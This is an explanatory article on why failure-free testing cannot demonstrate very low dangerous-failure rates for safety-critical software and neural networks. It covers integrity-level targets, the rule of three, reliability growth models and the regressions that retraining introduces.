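# Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates for neural networks and other learned components

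## Very low failure-rate targets and what it means to demonstrate one

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the flight controls of an airliner, the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant or the software of a driverless car. Regulators and standards bodies limit how often such systems may fail dangerously. The strictest limits range from one dangerous failure per ten million hours of operation to one per billion hours (about 114,000 years). Before the system enters service, someone has to argue that it will stay within its limit. The obvious way to get evidence is to test the system by running it for a long time and counting the failures.

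By the early 1990s, researchers had concluded that this evidence falls far short of demonstrating the strictest limits. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that demonstrating such limits statistically always takes more test time than is practical. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion using a different statistical argument. Both papers dealt with conventional software, whose rules programmers write down. The question now also arises for learned components, which get their behaviour from training on data. Most of these are neural networks, large formulas with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples.

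### How engineers state the requirement

A failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation, or per mile for a vehicle. It suits a system that works continuously, like an autopilot or a network that looks for pedestrians in camera images. Other systems stand idle until something else goes wrong, such as Littlewood and Strigini's example of an emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. The natural measure there is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on a given occasion when it is needed. Choosing the unit takes judgement. Flight-control failures are most likely to endanger an aircraft at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may describe the risk better than a rate per hour.

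IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in most industries outside aviation and medicine, uses both measures. It sorts safety functions into four integrity levels, grades that state how demanding the safety requirement on a function is. The standard's own term is safety integrity level, or SIL, and SIL 4 is the strictest. IEC, the body that publishes the standard, gives the target figures in two tables, one for functions that a plant rarely needs and one for functions in frequent or continuous use. PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, reproduces the bands:

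| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Hourly limit in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | one in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | one in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | one in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | one in 100 million hours |

The two scales agree at about one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, close to 10^4, so a function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in ten will fail about once in 10^5 hours. The scales diverge when demands are more frequent. A function with a probability of failure on demand of 10^-2 lets through one hazard a century if demands come yearly, but about one every four days if they come hourly. Analog Devices, a chip maker, gives this as the reason the standard changes to an hourly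 measure above one demand a year. The hourly scale is the right one for a learned component that steers a car or monitors the road.

### The targets and where they come from

In civil aviation, the more harm a failure could cause, the less likely it must be. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for large airliners, engineers first list the aircraft's failure conditions, the dangerous states that failures or errors could bring about. A hazardous condition, which might kill a few of the people on board, must have an average probability on the order of 10^-7 per flight hour or less. A catastrophic condition, which means two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

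The 10^-9 target dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority estimated that severe accidents from all causes occurred about once per million flight hours, and that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one such accident in ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. Checking every hazard against that shared total was onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or 10^-9 per hour.

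The 10^-9 figure rests on two round estimates, and the FAA treats it as approximate. A calculated value within a factor of three of the target can still pass, but meeting the target is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA also says that its numerical targets are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to extend 10^-9 to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

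Littlewood and Strigini show why a target of one failure in a billion hours may be needed by considering a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. If each aircraft flies about nine hours a day, the fleet accumulates some 10^8 flight hours. At a rate of 10^-9 per hour, the chance that the failure ever occurs in the fleet is about 0.1. That is the chance for one system, and an airliner has many. If each aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the 10^-9 limit, about ten catastrophic failures would be expected over the fleet's lifetime. Relaxing the target for just one condition to 10^-7 per hour would allow about ten more.

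Other industries have similar figures. Littlewood and Strigini mention a safety-critical processor for urban trains with a required failure probability below 10^-12 per hour. The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 has a figure of 10^-8 per hour at its strictest level, which covers only random hardware failures.

Human driving offers a rougher comparison. The United States has about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At an average speed of 25 to 30 miles per hour, that distance takes between 3.3 and 4 million hours, so the rate is roughly 3 x 10^-7 deaths per hour of driving. Numerically, this falls in the SIL 2 band and is only about three times the Concorde allowance for all catastrophic system failures together. The comparison is loose because the road figure counts deaths from every cause, including drunk driving, while the aviation figure counts events that aircraft systems cause.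 Still, it places ordinary driving just outside what Butler and Finelli call the ultrareliable region, which begins below 10^-7 failures per hour. Ultra-high reliability here means any rate in that region, which includes SIL 3, SIL 4, the ISO 26262 figure and the aviation target for catastrophic conditions.

The restriction to random hardware failures matters a great deal for learned components, because the wrong outputs of a trained network do not come from worn parts. Hardware parts wear out, break or suffer electrical disturbances, and manufacturers can collect lifetimes from thousands of identical parts. Engineers can then use these data to calculate very low failure probabilities. For example, if an aircraft needs only one of two independent channels, and each has a 10^-5 chance of failing in an hour's flight, the chance that both fail in that hour is 10^-10. Engineers can calculate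 this without testing the pair for ten billion hours. The standards use the term "systematic" for failures that come from a mistake in the specification or design. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) explains that all software failures count as systematic.

Standards differ on whether these numbers apply to software at all. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation figure with the words "excluding software faults". According to Ladkin, IEC 61508 sets no acceptable failure rate for software because nobody knows very well how to evaluate a failure rate that arises from design. Draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 did accept a number for safety-critical software, but never one lower than 10^-4 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini find the aviation exemption hard to defend. If 10^-9 follows from an analysis of the risk to passengers, it has to cover every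 cause of the catastrophe, including design faults.

### Why a fixed program fails at random

A program does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start and stay until somebody removes them. An ordinary deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input and internal state. Butler and Finelli grant that, to this extent, software reliability has no meaning, because the program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But failures still occur at random times, because the program's environment supplies inputs in an unpredictable order and a small share of those inputs triggers a fault.

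A trained network behaves in the same way. Once engineers freeze its adjustable numbers, the network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Suppose a pedestrian detector always misses a person in dark clothes on a wet road with a low sun behind them. Whether a particular car encounters that scene is a matter of chance. If cars with this detector encounter it on average once in two million hours, and the miss is dangerous each time, this one weakness adds 5 x 10^-7 per hour to the failure rate, which is more than the whole death rate of human driving.

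The same detector would have a lower failure rate in a place where wet roads and low sun seldom coincide. A failure rate therefore depends on both the component and its operating conditions, which are the inputs and situations it meets in use and how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary software, noting that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

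Butler and Finelli put the argument into a formula. Let p be the probability that a single input leads to a failure. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is then

1 - (1 - p)^n.

If the system processes K inputs per hour and runs for t hours, then n = Kt, and for small p the expression is very close to

1 - e^(-Kpt).

This is the standard formula for events that occur at random at a constant rate, here Kp failures per hour. Mathematically, a faulty program can therefore be treated much like a part that breaks without warning.

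The factor K makes a large difference. A digital flight-control system receives about ten inputs a second, or 36,000 an hour. At that rate, one dangerous error per million inputs is one about every 28 hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that p must be no more than 2.78 x 10^-15 per input for a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission.

The formula assumes that each input is an independent draw and that p stays constant over time. Consecutive camera frames violate the first assumption, because a scene that causes a network to fail in one frame will often cause it to fail in the next. Counting whole encounters instead of frames removes much of this problem. Butler and Finelli remark that a changing p would make the tester's task harder, because the tester would have to estimate a separate value for each point in the mission.

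### Achieving a low rate and demonstrating it

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three tasks: choosing the target, building a system that meets it, and gaining justified confidence that it does. Building such a system does not provide the evidence needed for that confidence. Some products with complex software are very reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this from the record of many switches in use. Littlewood and Strigini hold that the best design practice could produce a new system that meets an ultra-high target, but nobody would know it had until the system had been through a very large amount of operation.

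Ladkin, following work by Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby, distinguishes two kinds of probability. The chance that a randomly selected input makes the system fail dangerously is an aleatory probability. Its value is fixed by the system and its surroundings, but generally nobody knows it. An assessor works with an epistemic probability, which expresses what they can justifiably believe given the available evidence. Good engineering lowers the aleatory probability, but a regulator deciding whether passengers may board can rely only on the epistemic one.

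The infeasibility argument is that developers cannot show by testing, before release, that a neural network has a failure rate of 10^-9 or better. The argument does not rule out that the network has such a rate.

Demonstrating a very low failure rate by testing alone requires failure-free testing, meaning operation without a dangerous failure, for long enough to bring the upper confidence bound below the target. That bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test result at a stated confidence, such as 95%. For a target of 10^-9 per hour, the test would have to run for billions of hours. Shorter tests distinguish poorly between good and bad systems. Suppose two components have failure rates of 10^-9 and 10^-5 per hour, and each runs for 1,000 hours under realistic conditions. The first has a 99.9999% chance of finishing without a failure, and the second still has a 99% chance,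 even though its failure rate is ten thousand times higher.

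## How many failure-free hours a target requires

The length of a failure-free test follows from the constant-rate formula that Butler and Finelli used. Write λ for the failure rate per hour. The chance that a component runs for t hours without a dangerous failure is then

e^(-λt).

This chance shrinks as the test gets longer. A tester who wants 95% confidence chooses t so that a component exactly at the target rate would get through only 5% of the time:

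e^(-λt) = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives λt = ln 20 = 2.996, so

t = 3.0 / λ.

A component with a failure rate above the target passes the test even less often, so if the test ends without a failure, the tester can rule out every rate of λ or more at 95% confidence. Equivalently, t failure-free hours put a 95% upper confidence bound of 3/t on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug researchers use it too. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is one in 1,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers have discussed the rule since 1975.

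The calculation for a system that acts on demand is nearly the same. If the system fails on a proportion p of demands and the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 - p), which is close to 3.0/p when p is small. For a probability of failure on demand of 10^-3, the exact answer is 2,995 demands and the rule of three gives 3,000.

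The multiplier for a confidence level C is -ln(1 - C), which is 0.69 at 50%, 2.3 at 90%, 3.0 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. The table gives the failure-free time for one unit running continuously, and its last column gives the calendar time for 10,000 units running in parallel.

| Target per hour | 50% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 95%, with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
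| 10^-5 | 6.9 x 10^4 hours (7.9 years) | 2.3 x 10^5 hours (26 years) | 3.0 x 10^5 hours (34 years) | 4.6 x 10^5 hours (53 years) | 30 hours |
| 10^-6 | 6.9 x 10^5 hours (79 years) | 2.3 x 10^6 hours (263 years) | 3.0 x 10^6 hours (342 years) | 4.6 x 10^6 hours (526 years) | 12 days |
| 10^-7 | 6.9 x 10^6 hours (790 years) | 2.3 x 10^7 hours (2,600 years) | 3.0 x 10^7 hours (3,400 years) | 4.6 x 10^7 hours (5,300 years) | 4 months |
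| 10^-8 | 6.9 x 10^7 hours (7,900 years) | 2.3 x 10^8 hours (26,000 years) | 3.0 x 10^8 hours (34,000 years) | 4.6 x 10^8 hours (53,000 years) | 3.4 years |
| 10^-9 | 6.9 x 10^8 hours (79,000 years) | 2.3 x 10^9 hours (263,000 years) | 3.0 x 10^9 hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 x 10^9 hours (526,000 years) | 34 years |

Accepting 50% confidence instead of 95% cuts the required test time by a factor of only about four, while each tenfold tightening of the target multiplies it by ten. At a target of 10^-9 failures per hour, a test at 50% confidence would still take one unit 79,000 years.

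The same formula gives manageable tests for ordinary equipment. *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from DOT&E, the US Defense Department's test office, uses the example of a howitzer that must average 62.5 hours between failures. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 187 failure-free hours, or about eight days. More demanding targets require much longer tests. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) considers a control system with a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours, a little over a year. For 99% confidence, the test must run for about 46,000 hours without a failure, which is more than five years.

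Protection systems are easier to test, because their requirements are stated per demand and testers can often simulate demands much faster than a real plant would produce them. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand requires 46,000 failure-free demands. Engineers ran such a test on the software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

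### When hours on many units add up

In the last column of the table, 10,000 units running for one hour each count the same as one unit running for 10,000 hours. This is correct if the failure rate stays constant and the units meet independently chosen situations. Ten thousand copies of a pedestrian detector that all replay the same recording provide no more evidence than one copy.

The constant failure rate is the more doubtful assumption. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that running a million copies of a program for an hour gives no confidence that the program will run for two hours. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it completes 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

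For a single copy, the rule of three gives a correct bound in this example. After 35,040 clean hours the upper bound is 8.6 x 10^-5 per hour, and the true average of one failure every four years is lower, at 2.9 x 10^-5 per hour. With 10,000 copies over the same four years, the total is 350 million clean hours and the bound falls to 8.6 x 10^-9 per hour. All 10,000 copies then fail on the same day, and the true average is more than 3,000 times higher than the bound.

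A learned component can have the same problem with conditions that occur only at certain times. Ten thousand cars driving through one dry summer collect many hours quickly, but those hours don't show how the component performs in snow. Adding units shortens the calendar time only for hazards that can occur at any time during the test.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if many components with failure rates at or above the target were tested, no more than 5% of them would pass. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that a component that has passed meets the target. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence this way, as a more than 19-in-20 chance that the claim holds.

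That reading needs an extra assumption about how common good components were before the test. Suppose developers submit 1,000 components, of which ten are a hundred times better than the target and 990 narrowly miss it. Nearly all of the ten pass, and so do about 50 of the others. About five in six of the components that pass therefore miss the target, even though the test works as designed. The two readings agree if the tester starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, which is itself a substantial assumption. Bayesian methods make such starting assumptions explicit.

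The confidence level also accounts only for chance in which situations came up during the test. It does not account for a test route that differs from real use, or for failures that nobody noticed.

### Good components often fail the test

A zero-failure test also rejects many components that meet the target. If the test lasts 3.0/λ hours, a component exactly at the target rate passes 5% of the time, and one with half that rate passes 22% of the time. Even a component with a tenth of the target rate passes only 74% of the time (e^(-0.3)). For a 95% chance of passing, the component's failure rate has to be about 58 times lower than the target. A developer who wants that chance of demonstrating 10^-7 failures per hour would therefore need a component with a true rate of about 1.7 x 10^-9 per hour.

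Reliability engineers call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a guide from the British Safety and Reliability Society, points out that removing both risks would take an infinitely long test. The zero-failure plan gives the shortest test for a given consumer's risk, but it raises the producer's risk.

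Testers can reduce the producer's risk by allowing a failure or two, but the test then has to last longer. With one failure allowed, a component passes if it has no failures or one, and the chance of that is e^(-λt) x (1 + λt). This falls to 5% when λt is 4.7. With two failures allowed, λt has to reach 6.3. For a target of 10^-7 per hour at 95% confidence, the plans compare as follows:

| Failures allowed | Multiplier | Test time on one unit | Chance that a component at the target passes | Chance that one ten times better passes |
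|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3,400 years | 5% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5,400 years | 5% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7,200 years | 5% | 97% |

The tester has to decide before the test starts how many failures to allow. Suppose a tester plans to allow none, sees one, and then extends the test to 4.7/λ hours, passing the component if no more occur. A component exactly at the target now has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it gets two chances to pass.

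Daniels and Tudor write that the experiment must start again after any failure, but strictly this is necessary only if the developers change the component. If they leave it unchanged, the failure counts against it and the test can continue under a plan that allows for failures. In practice, few developers would knowingly leave a dangerous fault in place for thousands of hours to preserve their statistics.

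### Life testing and the exception for slow systems

Butler and Finelli did the calculation for a system with a permitted failure probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission, or 10^-10 per hour, which is ten times stricter than the aviation target for catastrophic conditions. They considered life testing, a standard method for hardware, in which the tester runs n copies under real operating conditions until r of them have failed and then judges the design by how long that took.

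The shortest such test stops at the first failure. If the system only just meets its requirement and n copies are tested at the same time, the first failure takes 10^10/n hours on average. That is 1.14 million years with one copy, about 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system.

A single failure is also weak evidence. If the tester sets the threshold so that a system at the required rate has only a 5% chance of rejection, a system ten times worse will still pass more than half the time. To reduce that chance to about 1%, the tester has to wait for three failures, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies of a system at the required rate. The tester could stop sooner if the copies have run for a combined 8.18 x 10^9 hours with fewer than three failures, because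 the system is then certain to pass. But that would still take 93 years, and the pass would only show with about 99% confidence that the system is better than 10^-9 per hour, not that it meets the required 10^-10.

There is one kind of system for which Butler and Finelli accept that testing can reach the ultra-reliable region: a system that receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If the system receives K inputs per hour, a ten-hour mission contains 10K inputs. To keep the chance of failure in the mission at 10^-9, the system may fail on at most one input in 10K x 10^9. The expected wait for a failure is that number of inputs multiplied by the time each test takes. At 0.1 seconds per test, the results are:

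| How often inputs arrive in use | Expected test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| Ten per second | 1.14 million years |
| One per minute | 1,900 years |
| One per hour | 32 years |
| One per day | 1.3 years |
| One per month | 16 days |

These are average waiting times until a failure for a system exactly at its limit. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets its limit would take a failure-free test three times as long, or about four years for a system with one input a day. That is still feasible, and several computers could share the work.

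The exception is narrow, however. The application, not the tester, determines how often inputs arrive, and flight-control systems and networks that process camera images of the road belong in the first row of the table. Butler and Finelli expect slower systems to do more computation on each input, so 0.1 seconds is optimistic for the lower rows. A person or program also has to check every output, which often takes longer than producing it.

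Checking outputs is particularly difficult for learned components. Consider a network that reads one medical scan a day and has to meet the same requirement. A test at 95% confidence would need about 1.2 billion different scans, in the proportions that occur in real use, each with a known correct answer. The network could easily process a scan in 0.1 seconds, but fast hardware doesn't help collect the scans or establish the correct answers.

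### The table in IEC 61508 and its conditions

IEC 61508 contains the same arithmetic in Annex D of its seventh part. The annex is for developers who want to reuse existing software on the strength of its operating record. It is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table of the failure-free demands or hours needed for each integrity level:

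| Level | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 x 10^2 | 4.6 x 10^2 | 3 x 10^6 | 4.6 x 10^6 |
| SIL 2 | 3 x 10^3 | 4.6 x 10^3 | 3 x 10^7 | 4.6 x 10^7 |
| SIL 3 | 3 x 10^4 | 4.6 x 10^4 | 3 x 10^8 | 4.6 x 10^8 |
| SIL 4 | 3 x 10^5 | 4.6 x 10^5 | 3 x 10^9 | 4.6 x 10^9 |

(Their copy has 4.6 x 10^5 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. This must be a slip, because it is less than the figure for 95%.)

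Each entry applies the rule of three, or its 99% equivalent, to the strictest rate in the band. For SIL 4 that rate is 10^-9 per hour, which requires 3 x 10^9 hours. Ladkin and Littlewood use the other end of the band, 10^-8 per hour, and get 3 x 10^8 hours. Their figure is enough to support a SIL 4 claim, because a component with a rate just below 10^-8 already qualifies. The longer time in Annex D supports a claim to the strictest rate in the band. Hours quoted for an integrity level are ambiguous unless the writer says which end of the band they used, because the two answers differ by a factor of ten.

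Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because developers were taking hours from their logs, comparing them with the table and declaring their software fit for SIL 2, 3 or 4. In a typical case they describe, a client has logged about 10^8 failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. That is more than their own table requires, but only a third of what Annex D lists at 95% confidence. They argue that the number of hours alone cannot show that the software is fit, because the formula applies only under strict conditions.

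The inputs in the new use must follow the same distribution as those in the log, and a log of hours does not establish this. For an operating system, a single "input" is everything that arrives between start-up and shut-down, with its timing, and such a sequence will almost never occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that exactly the logged sequences would have to recur in future, and doubt that anyone could demonstrate this. Their condition is stricter than sampling theory requires, because future sequences can differ from the logged ones if both come from the same distribution.

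Their example of a maintenance mode shows why small differences matter. Some industrial software stops performing its normal function when it receives a particular combination of inputs that only the maintainers know. The operating record contains no such combination. If the new application produces it once in a million hours, this alone adds 10^-6 per hour to the failure rate, ten times the SIL 3 limit.

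A program's surroundings can change as well as its inputs. In another of their cases, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Testing with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence, however many hours it ran.

The program must also carry nothing over from one run to the next. The Linux kernel breaks this condition. It deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up so that it can use the contents to generate random numbers. A frozen network that classifies one image at a time meets the condition more easily than an operating system does. But a network that tracks pedestrians from frame to frame carries information forward, which is another reason to count whole encounters or drives instead of frames.

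Finally, the upper bound of 3/t after t failure-free hours holds only if the people keeping the log notice every dangerous failure. If they notice only half, the bound rises to 6/t, and if they notice one in ten, it rises to 30/t. An operating system crash is usually obvious, but a failure to recognize a pedestrian may leave no trace in the log if the pedestrian steps back in time. A learned component's failure-free record can therefore partly reflect failures that went unnoticed.

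Daniels and Tudor think problems of this kind count against the whole approach. They consider it unwarranted to assume a constant probability of failure for most software, though they think the assumption may be acceptable for something as simple as an interlock with no memory. Their criticism casts doubt on what a long failure-free record can establish, but it doesn't support the idea that a shorter record would be enough.

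### The infeasibility argument

With these results, the argument against demonstrating very low failure rates by testing can be set out in four premises:

1. The target is very low, for example 10^-7 to 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour.
2. If a component runs for t hours without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is only about 3/t at 95% confidence.
3. The test time that developers can afford before release is far shorter than 3 divided by the target.
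4. No other evidence available before release closes the gap.

It follows that developers cannot demonstrate before release that the component meets its target.

The 3/t bound assumes that the component does not change during the test and that test conditions match real use. If developers retrain the component halfway through, or test it on easier roads than it will meet in service, t failure-free hours support a weaker claim than 3/t. Violating these assumptions usually strengthens the argument that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. The exception is a test deliberately made harder than real use, in which an hour may provide more evidence than an hour of normal operation.

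The failure-rate bound that testing can establish depends partly on how many copies the tester can afford to run. Ten copies running for a year without failure accumulate 87,600 hours, which gives a bound of 3.4 x 10^-5 per hour. With 10,000 copies, the bound falls to 3.4 x 10^-8, which is inside the ultra-reliable region but still 34 times the aviation target for catastrophic conditions. Butler and Finelli had expensive flight computers in mind when they assumed ten copies. A company with thousands of test vehicles could establish a much lower bound, provided the vehicles meet varied conditions and the software stays fixed.

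The claim about other evidence is the hardest to defend, because it covers every method anyone might propose. Littlewood examined three kinds of such evidence for conventional software. He found little data connecting good development practice with the reliability of the finished product, and such data would give only an average anyway. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A formal proof may contain errors, or may show that the program meets a specification that is wrong. He concluded that such indirect evidence is, if anything, weaker than watching the system run.

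Daniels and Tudor are more optimistic about disciplined development. They point out that in nearly 30 years of airline service, software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B or its successor has never caused the loss of an aircraft with passengers aboard by failing to implement its requirements. This is impressive evidence about a development method, but it comes from years of use after release. It also concerns programs that engineers could check against written requirements, and nobody can write down in advance what a pedestrian detector should do with each possible image.

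## Why fixing or retraining during testing does not shorten the test

Developers who find a dangerous failure during a test usually fix the cause and continue with a new version. The total test time then covers several versions, so the 3/t bound no longer applies to it. Since the early 1970s, software engineers have tried to use the failure history of earlier versions. If each fix makes failures rarer, the trend might show how reliable the latest version is without a full-length test of it.

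### Reliability growth models

A reliability growth model is a formula that predicts future failure rates from the record of failures found and fixed. Developers run the program until it fails, note how long that took, repair the fault and run the program again. The times between failures should get longer. The developers then fit a curve to these times and use it to estimate the program's failure rate after the last repair.

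Butler and Finelli examined whether such a model could reach the ultra-reliable region. Their data came from an experiment at Boeing that Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, reported to NASA. Nagel and Skrivan ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs, which allowed them to estimate the failure rates of individual faults. One of the six programs, called A1, had these failure probabilities at successive stages of debugging:

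| Stage | Failure probability per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

Nagel and Skrivan found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost in a straight line as they corrected errors. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar tracking programs, found roughly the same pattern. For program A1, Butler and Finelli fitted the line

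ln p = 0.2358 - 1.415n,

where n is the stage and p is the failure probability per input. On this line, each fix divides the failure probability by e^1.415, or about 4.1.

The flight-control example allows at most 2.78 x 10^-15 failures per input. The line first falls below that limit at stage 24, so the developers must find and remove 23 faults. The 23rd fault appears on average once in 1.07 x 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it takes about 340,000 years.

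A system exactly at the limit would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once, so the growth model shortens the wait by a factor of only 3.4. The wait cannot be much shorter, because the program's failure rate stays above the limit until the last fix brings it below. If that fix reduces the failure rate about fourfold, the program can fail at most about four times as often as the limit allows while the developers wait for the last fault.

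The other five programs gave similar results. Program B2 improved about 37-fold with each fix and needed only nine fixes, but its last fault would take 45,000 years to appear. Program A3 improved by a factor of 1.7 per fix and needed 58 fixes, and its last fault would take 680,000 years to appear. Butler and Finelli also considered a slower system that receives one input a minute and must fail less than once in 10^9 hours. With tests running 1,000 times faster than real time, finding the last fault would take between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program.

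All these figures assume that the straight line continues far beyond the data. This is optimistic for program A1, because each fix between stages 3 and 6 reduced the failure probability by a factor of only about 1.5. At that rate, the developers would need about 65 more fixes after stage 6 instead of 18.

### Why later fixes help less

Littlewood and Strigini show the same slowdown in test data from a command and control system. After every tenth failure, they used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next one. They do not give the unit of time, but the ratio in the last column does not depend on it.

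| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

By the 130th failure, testing had taken about 70 times the mean time to failure that the program had reached. If the ratio stopped rising there, reaching a mean time to failure of 10^7 hours, or 10^-7 failures per hour, would take 7 x 10^8 hours of debugging. A failure-free test of an unchanged program demonstrates the same rate at 95% confidence in 3 x 10^7 hours.

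The slowdown occurs because some faults cause errors much more often than others. Testing tends to find the frequent ones first, and removing them greatly improves the program. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of execution. Each of these faults has a rate of 2.3 x 10^-8 errors per hour, so five of them together exceed 10^-7 per hour. A program with 100 such faults would fail about once in 50 years, and each repair would lower its failure rate by just 1%.

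Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, turned this mechanism into a worst-case formula. A fault that shows itself λ times per hour survives t hours of debugging with probability e^(-λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is therefore

λe^(-λt).

A fault's contribution is small if the fault is frequent, because debugging has almost certainly removed it, or if it is very rare, because it seldom causes failures. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et).

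This bound requires an estimate of N but no extrapolation from a fitted curve. With ten initial faults, lowering the bound to 10^-7 per hour takes 3.7 x 10^7 hours, or 4,200 years. That is slightly longer than the failure-free test at 95% confidence, and the result is weaker because it limits only the expected failure rate.

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged. They also consider repairs that introduce a new fault, and find that the bound on the new fault has to be counted from the time of the repair. Over a long period this makes little difference if such repairs are rare and early. Littlewood and Strigini are more worried about the period just after a repair. Most growth models treat repairs as perfect or average out the bad ones, but there is no limit to how much harm a single bad repair can do. In their view, the only way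 to gain confidence that a repair did no damage is to run the program for a long time without a failure.

### What retraining can break

An engineer can often fix a conventional program by editing a few lines, and can trace which other parts of the program use them. Developers of a learned component usually add examples of the situation where it failed to the training data and retrain it. Retraining a neural network can change all of its parameters, and each parameter helps compute the outputs for many different inputs. A detector retrained to recognize pedestrians against a low sun may therefore miss some cyclists at dusk that it used to recognize.

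Machine-learning researchers call such a loss a negative flip, meaning that the new version gets an input wrong that the old version got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that in image classification, flips typically occur near decision boundaries, the borders between inputs that the network assigns to different classes. Retraining moves these borders, and some inputs end up on the wrong side.

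In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips in five pairs of successive language model releases from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each model had seven to nine billion parameters. Both versions in a pair answered the same questions, with settings that make a model repeat its answer whenever it gets the same question. The ranges below cover the five updates.

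| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of previously correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | -0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, advanced science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 24% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% |
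| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but after every update the new model got some questions wrong that the old model had answered correctly. The rate of these errors was lowest for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on school mathematics, where the new model failed 31 of the 1,196 questions that the old model had answered correctly.

These percentages do not apply directly to a pedestrian detector. The models scored close to chance on GPQA, so many of the correct answers they lost after the updates were probably lucky guesses. The updates were also complete new releases, a much larger change than retraining a detector with a few thousand extra images. But the results do show that an average score can rise even when an update introduces many new errors, and a safety target allows hardly any.

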